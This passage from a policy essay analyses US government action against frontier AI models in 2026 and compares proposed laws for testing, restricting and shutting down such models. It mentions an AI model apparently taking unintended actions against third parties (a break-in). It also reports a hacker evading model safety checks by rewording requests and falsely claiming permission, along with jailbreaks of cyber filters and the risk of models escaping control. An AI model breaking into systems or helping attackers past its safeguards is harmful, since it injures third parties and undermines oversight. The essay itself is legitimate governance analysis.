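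Uren (2026) makes a broader objection in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He thinks keeping dangerous models from bad actors is an "unwinnable battle", because everyone will eventually be able to run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He describes a young man in Ethiopia who hacked at least 14 companies with two older American models after telling them he had permission. In more than 1,000 sessions, one model flagged a single violation and the other flagged nine, and he got past these by rewording his requests. Uren says a free Chinese model could now do the same work on the hacker's own machine. He would rather governments focused on improving defences.

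Supporters of controls can accept almost all of this, since a control that fails after six months still gives people six months to fix their systems. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, published in August, describes a "limited window" before AI-enabled attacks become far more widespread. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* urges every company that uses business software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months.

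The argument about gaining time justified giving Mythos Preview to defenders first, but it justifies the June order only if Fable's jailbreak let people do more than they already could with free models. The extra time is also wasted if defenders are among those who lose access.

### Should officials choose a company's customers?

Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American organisations, including many Fortune 500 companies. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, told Reuters that nobody knew how officials had picked the organisations or why everyone else was left out. He thought this gave the government too much power and raised questions about the rule of law. Sam Altman had no objection to extensive safety testing, but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

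Altman sells the product, so he would prefer to choose his own customers. But Coleman's concern applies even if every official is honest. A company on the list can repair its software or develop products with a model that its competitor cannot buy. If the competitor doesn't know why officials left it out, it cannot correct a mistake, and it may decide that criticising the administration is unwise.

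The argument for letting officials choose who gets access is that someone has to decide quickly. If a model can find security flaws in banking systems, it makes sense for banks to get it before game developers do. Anthropic didn't publish detailed criteria either when it chose the first users of Mythos Preview. Officials also have intelligence about suspicious applicants that a company lacks.

Urgency could justify drawing up the list in a hurry in June, but it is a weaker excuse for keeping the criteria secret months later, because the government can explain how an organisation qualifies without revealing any software flaw.

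### Is security the real reason?

The first condition of the test assumes that the government has been honest about its aim. A columnist in Business Standard argues that most of the trade restrictions governments have justified on security grounds in recent years were really meant to protect domestic business. The columnist suggests that the June order might have been "a bit of strong-arming" of a company the administration disliked.

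Officials' remarks gave people plenty of reason to suspect a grudge against Anthropic. Two days after the order, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that his department had kicked the company out "forever" and that every passing day proved it right, Fortune (2026) reported. Rasser (2026) reported in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that a senior defence official had called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex" during the earlier Pentagon dispute. But neither official ran the Commerce Department, and hostile officials can still be right about a security flaw. The government's treatment of similar cases and what officials wrote to each other at the time would be better evidence.

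| Possible motive | Evidence that would support it | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Real security concern | Test results from before the letter that show Fable gave attackers something new | The NSA reportedly confirmed the bypass, but nobody has published its results |
| Punishing a critic | Messages that link the order to Anthropic's politics; no action against rivals with the same flaw | GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, but OpenAI had to limit GPT-5.6, and Commerce lifted the order after Anthropic improved its filter |
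| Favouritism | Faster approval for friendly companies on similar evidence | OpenAI also had to wait; the criteria are secret |
| Protectionism | Access for American companies but not for equally well-vetted allies | The first approved list was entirely American; the EU's cyber agency waited until September |

Protectionism is a poor explanation for the June shutdown, because the shutdown stopped an American company from exporting its best product. It explains the later decisions about who got access somewhat better, because early access to Mythos 5 helps an American company compete with foreign ones. But American officials may also have found American organisations easier to vet. Comparing a rejected foreign applicant with an accepted American one would help distinguish between these explanations.

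Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably see personal animosity as a factor in the order, but his criticism does not depend on it. He argues that even if the government's technical case was sound, officials should not have settled the matter behind closed doors by taking one technology company's word over another's. Congress could examine the NSA's results and Commerce's messages in a closed session without revealing the jailbreak to hackers.

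A sincere official can also use the word "security" to avoid an argument. In October, Fidler and Kristoffersen (2026) wrote in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* that "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning about hard policy choices. They were writing about three bills in Congress. One would give power over frontier models to the Department of Homeland Security, another to private actors, and the third to the Commerce Department working with independent auditors. Legislators cannot decide which of these to trust just by calling AI a cybersecurity problem.

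The warning also applies to the June order. The statement "there is a cybersecurity risk" was true of Fable, as it is of almost any model that can write software. Officials still had to decide how much risk Fable added, who should bear the burden of reducing it, and for how long.

### Are voluntary measures too weak?

Other critics think the government has done too little. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that dangerous abilities required more than "voluntary, developer-controlled oversight". In Mother Jones' *The threat of human extinction will get Congress to act on AI* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI said it was very difficult for one company to shut down progress alone. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at the Harvard Kennedy School, added that he knew of no public evidence that AI companies had rehearsed an emergency shutdown.

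On 12 June, Anthropic withdrew two models from customers worldwide in less than five hours, in effect an unplanned drill. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a company could stop a model that had escaped from a test and was running on machines the company did not control, which would be harder.

These critics would also object to requiring proof of harm before the government acts. The first clear proof that a model had helped make a biological weapon might be an outbreak, and nobody can recall stolen weights. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. No such theft is publicly documented, but a successful one might well stay hidden.

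Waiting can also make the eventual response harsher. Lawfare warned that after another jump in abilities like Mythos's, policymakers might have to either crack down or accept the model. Something similar happened in June, when the voluntary testing framework was still unfinished and Commerce used an emergency power instead.

Taken too far, though, the same reasoning would justify keeping Fable offline for a year or dismissing every foreign engineer, because someone can always imagine a disaster bad enough to outweigh the harm these measures do. Governments should therefore need stronger evidence for measures that do more harm or are harder to undo. A plausible danger is enough to justify a 30-day test. A credible warning might be enough to begin a worldwide shutdown, but officials should have to support the warning with test results within days. Excluding foreign researchers needs much stronger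 evidence, since those who leave may join a rival and never come back.

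## What would a law on frontier AI need to contain?

In June the Commerce Department had no established procedure for checking the complaint against Fable 5 or ordering a partial fix, so it used an export rule that took the model offline worldwide. Rozenshtein wrote three days later that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to provide meaningful standards and a defined process. By December, legislators, companies and outside experts had proposed at least six designs for such a law. Most would let the government stop a dangerous model, but they differ on who decides that a model is dangerous and who can overrule that decision.

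### The main proposals

In his June essay, Amodei proposed mandatory third-party tests for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. A government agency could run them, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects. Companies would also have to protect their model weights and regularly test their own defences.

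Anthropic has since turned these ideas into a draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if officials could foresee that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

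At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) added embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of development. He still rejects a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he suggested companies might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Customers could presumably use the model in the meantime.

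Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with purpose-built emergency powers. It would follow the same process for every developer and choose remedies proportionate to the problem. It would also work towards mutual recognition with allies, so that the United States might eventually accept a British test.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper from November, proposes rules that draw on those for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs. Government scientists and security agencies would have six months to publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards required at each. Federal examiners would work inside the companies and check those safeguards while staff build the models.

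Three bills in Congress would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would rely on private verifiers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and Trahan has since revised it. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence to release any advanced model.

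A fourth bill, the American AI Security Act, would make developers submit models to the NSA before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

The European Union already has a law, the AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The Act places extra duties on developers of models that pose this risk, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August.

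| Design | Models covered | Who sets the danger levels | Who tests | What the state may order | Check on officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | Very large models from developers with over $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Congress, in the statute | Developers, with registered outside evaluators | Block release or use | Commerce must persuade a federal judge |
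| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Duties rise with the developer's revenue and resources | Developers write safety plans; verifiers judge them | Licensed private verifiers | Suspend or restrict development; fines | Emergency power needs an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models, including those used only inside the company | Federal government | Government evaluators inside the company | Block release, halt in an emergency, limit the growth of abilities | Common safety standards |
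| American AI Security Act | "Covered foundation models", before release and after major changes | Commerce, with Defense, the NSA and others | NSA | Changes before release | Developer may release if the review misses its deadline |
| Hazard-level framework | The most advanced models | Standards, energy, defence, intelligence and health agencies | Resident federal examiners | Safeguards for each level | Published levels; no role in content or business decisions |
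| Rasser's review agency | Any frontier model that raises comparable security questions | The agency | The agency | Emergency remedies in proportion to the problem | Safeguards against capture; one process for all |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties for the largest | The Act and the Commission | Developers; the Commission can run its own evaluation | Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal; fines | EU courts can review fines |

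### Setting the danger levels

Officials can easily check computing power and revenue, but neither directly measures danger. A cheap model distilled from a stronger one might fall below both thresholds and still be good at hacking. A law could add a threshold based on abilities. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests publishing a simple screen while keeping the detailed tests classified. Developers would then know in advance whether to expect a review, and hostile users would not learn exactly what the testers look for. Export rules for encryption similarly used published key lengths to determine when controls applied.

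Hazard levels are harder to define for models than for nuclear facilities, where inspectors can measure the radioactive material. The danger from a model depends partly on its filters. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share weights, but only Fable has the cyber safeguards. Regulators would need one rating for the weights, to decide how well a company must guard them against theft, and another for each version it offers to customers.

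In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King prefers to keep detailed technical standards out of the statute because AI abilities and best practices change. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier would judge whether a very large developer's own safety plan was adequate. But two verifiers could accept very different plans, and Hashim and colleagues note that the revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards.

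Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) instead calls for binding federal standards that officials develop in cycles, drawing on industry practice and independent experts. This seems a good answer to King's concern, since Congress can order an agency to keep a standard current without writing the standard itself.

### Examiners inside the company

Private verifiers could probably start work sooner than a new government inspection agency. But Representative Josh Gottheimer, who introduced the American AI Security Act with Republican Mike Lawler, says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. A tester without clearance could miss a danger that an intelligence agency already knows about.

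The unsigned framework compares its examiners to the Pentagon staff who work inside weapons factories. The examiners would have full access to a company's facilities and models. METR's team at Anthropic also has broad access, but by agreement with the company, whereas a developer could not dismiss a federal examiner for asking difficult questions.

Resident examiners could also catch problems that a test just before release would miss, such as the Hugging Face break-in. The SAFE AI Act addresses this by requiring tests before a company uses a model internally.

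Examiners need definite rules to enforce. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue for constraints on development and deployment that people can verify, report and independently audit. For instance, an examiner could check whether a company disconnected its test machines from the internet, but would struggle to check whether it took "appropriate" care.

### From a warning to a shutdown

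A good law would give officials several remedies short of a shutdown. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to add safeguards, restrict a model's sale or withdraw the model. The Commission can also make a developer's own commitments binding and impose fines.

But the Commission has not used these powers quickly. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and more than four months later the Commission was still planning to open an investigation. The Act does not require approval before release, and its research exemption may put internal tests beyond the Commission's reach. An American law based on the Act would need to cover internal tests explicitly.

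The law would also have to specify what happens to existing powers. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce could halt a model only through a judge, and no other federal agency could suspend it. Unless such a clause clearly covered export controls, officials in a hurry could bypass the new procedure by sending another "is informed" letter.

Developers also need to be able to carry out a shutdown order. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would require them to maintain ways to suspend or shut down advanced systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

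Some proposals would also make companies liable for harm that officials failed to prevent. The unsigned framework limits this liability to AI used in high-risk military and intelligence work. A company could face civil liability and penalties if it knowingly concealed serious risks, recklessly ignored warning signs or misrepresented its system's safety. According to the framework, legal protections written for makers of traditional weapons can currently shield AI companies.

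The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as the Hugging Face break-in. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) proposes applying the rule for dynamite blasting, under which a company pays for the damage no matter how careful it was. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse if they volunteer for certification by a private body that the government oversees.

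Congress could combine these ideas. It could make developers pay when their tests harm third parties, since developers control their own tests. They have less control over a determined spy with a false identity, so Congress could protect them from lawsuits over harm that such a spy causes. That protection might persuade them to accept outside inspection.

### A jailbreak three days after release

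Suppose that three days after a company releases a model, a large customer credibly reports that a simple request gets past the model's cyber filters.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the outside evaluator would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent risk that the bill covers. Commerce would then have to convince a federal judge in Washington that the jailbreak could soon lead to damage or injuries above the bill's thresholds. If the company showed that weaker models produced the same results, as Anthropic did after the June order, Commerce would probably lose. If the NSA had used the jailbreak to get a working attack on a bank, officials could show the judge that evidence in private. Judges can act within a day in an emergency. The judge might also order a milder remedy than a shutdown, such as sending all questions about software security to an older model.

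Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the company would report a critical safety incident to a new under secretary of commerce. The commerce secretary could then suspend or restrict the company's AI development if the secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk". This would not require a judge's prior approval, so an order could come the same day. A restriction could presumably leave the model available to most customers while the company repaired its filters. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, which would give the company a strong incentive to comply before contesting the order.

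Anthropic's bill protects companies better when a reported danger turns out not to be real, but it might not allow even a brief suspension over a jailbreak that helped criminals steal $200 million. The FRONTIER Act protects the public better when the danger is real, though Howard Lutnick could again take a model offline on evidence that no outsider had checked.

A better rule would let the secretary impose a temporary restriction immediately, but the restriction would expire after three days unless a judge renewed it. In June, this would have brought the dispute before a judge by Monday the 15th. A resident examiner could repeat the jailbreak on the day of the report and try it on harder targets.

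The judge would also need a way to compare jailbreaks, and the industry's proposed scale could help. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft from the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. The draft scores each jailbreak from zero to three on four criteria, and gives the most weight to how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do.

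The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then. Even the final version would need an independent scorer, since a developer has a reason to give jailbreaks of its own model low scores.

### Capture, politics, delay and small developers

Critics of a new agency fear that the industry will capture it, so that officials end up serving the companies they oversee. AI companies have the technical knowledge and can offer examiners well-paid jobs. Rasser replies that the current system is already open to capture, because in June one company's unvalidated claims could determine what happened to another company's product. An agency would still receive calls from people like Andy Jassy, but the law could require it to test their claims and record the results.

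Private verifiers face more direct pressure if the developer chooses and pays them. ARI would start with government examiners and bring in accredited private verifiers only once the market for them was robust enough to resist capture. This would take longer, but it seems sensible while so few organisations can do the work.

Political control is a problem even if companies have no influence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at Commerce's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were informally answering to a White House office. Several of the proposals would give Commerce more power, and the president can dismiss its secretary. Published criteria, written reasons and a judge's approval would make it harder to punish a critic, but officials could still investigate companies they disliked more often than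 others.

The American AI Security Act gives the NSA 30 days to test a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and lets the developer release the model if the government misses the deadline. Sixty days is almost a third of the average American lead over Chinese models. The automatic release would stop officials from stalling a company indefinitely, but it could also allow the release of a dangerous model because the NSA was short of staff. A law could let a judge grant one further extension if the tests had already found a serious risk.

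A law can also take effect too late. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Department emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. AI models could change considerably in that time, given that Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only eight months before the draft appeared.

Smaller developers fear rules that only a large company can afford. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt them, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that an earlier Obernolte-Trahan draft applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. But a small laboratory can build a dangerous model. The government could test its models for free instead of requiring the paperwork that larger companies face, and the emergency powers should apply to it too.

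None of these measures could recall a Chinese model that people have already downloaded. Gottheimer's separate China FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices, but a hacker could still run one on a home computer.

### What can Congress pass?

In June, Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, began with a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state AI laws. Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's oversight provisions as the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

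*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Senate negotiators were working on in September. The draft would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws. Advocacy groups objected to overriding state laws. In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other organisations asked for mandatory federal standards and independent audits, with states free to go further. That month, Senator Rand Paul blocked a bill that would have required a kill switch for rogue AI systems.

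Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, published six principles for a federal law in October. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, replied for the libertarian Cato Institute that a federal law would help only if it replaced the differing state rules. Democrats have since moved further from Londono's position, and none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws.

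The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to Lau and colleagues. They will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster, the Senate's usual way of blocking a bill. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

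Some Republicans are interested. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate commerce committee, told WFTV that he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk (*Senator proposes select committee on AI*). But Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three bills. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says they are still talking. Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

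Wiblin therefore suggests starting with measures that both parties already like, including better protection of model weights, and attaching some provisions to bills that Congress has to pass. Weight security looks like the best candidate for an early law because it addresses the theft that national security officials fear without cutting off any customer's access to a model.

Senator Maggie Hassan's proposal needs more work. Hassan, who will chair the homeland security committee, wants to stop companies from releasing models until they prove they have safeguards against helping terrorists. In NHPR's *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026), she said government investigators had got detailed attack instructions from four popular chatbots within about 12 hours. That is a strong argument for a minimum standard, but probably no developer can make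 a model that resists every jailbreak, so a law demanding perfect safeguards would block every release.

States may act before Congress does. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that on 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for California to set its own safety standards, require independent tests throughout a model's development, and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco, so a shutdown order from California could cut off customers worldwide, as the Commerce Department's letter did in June.
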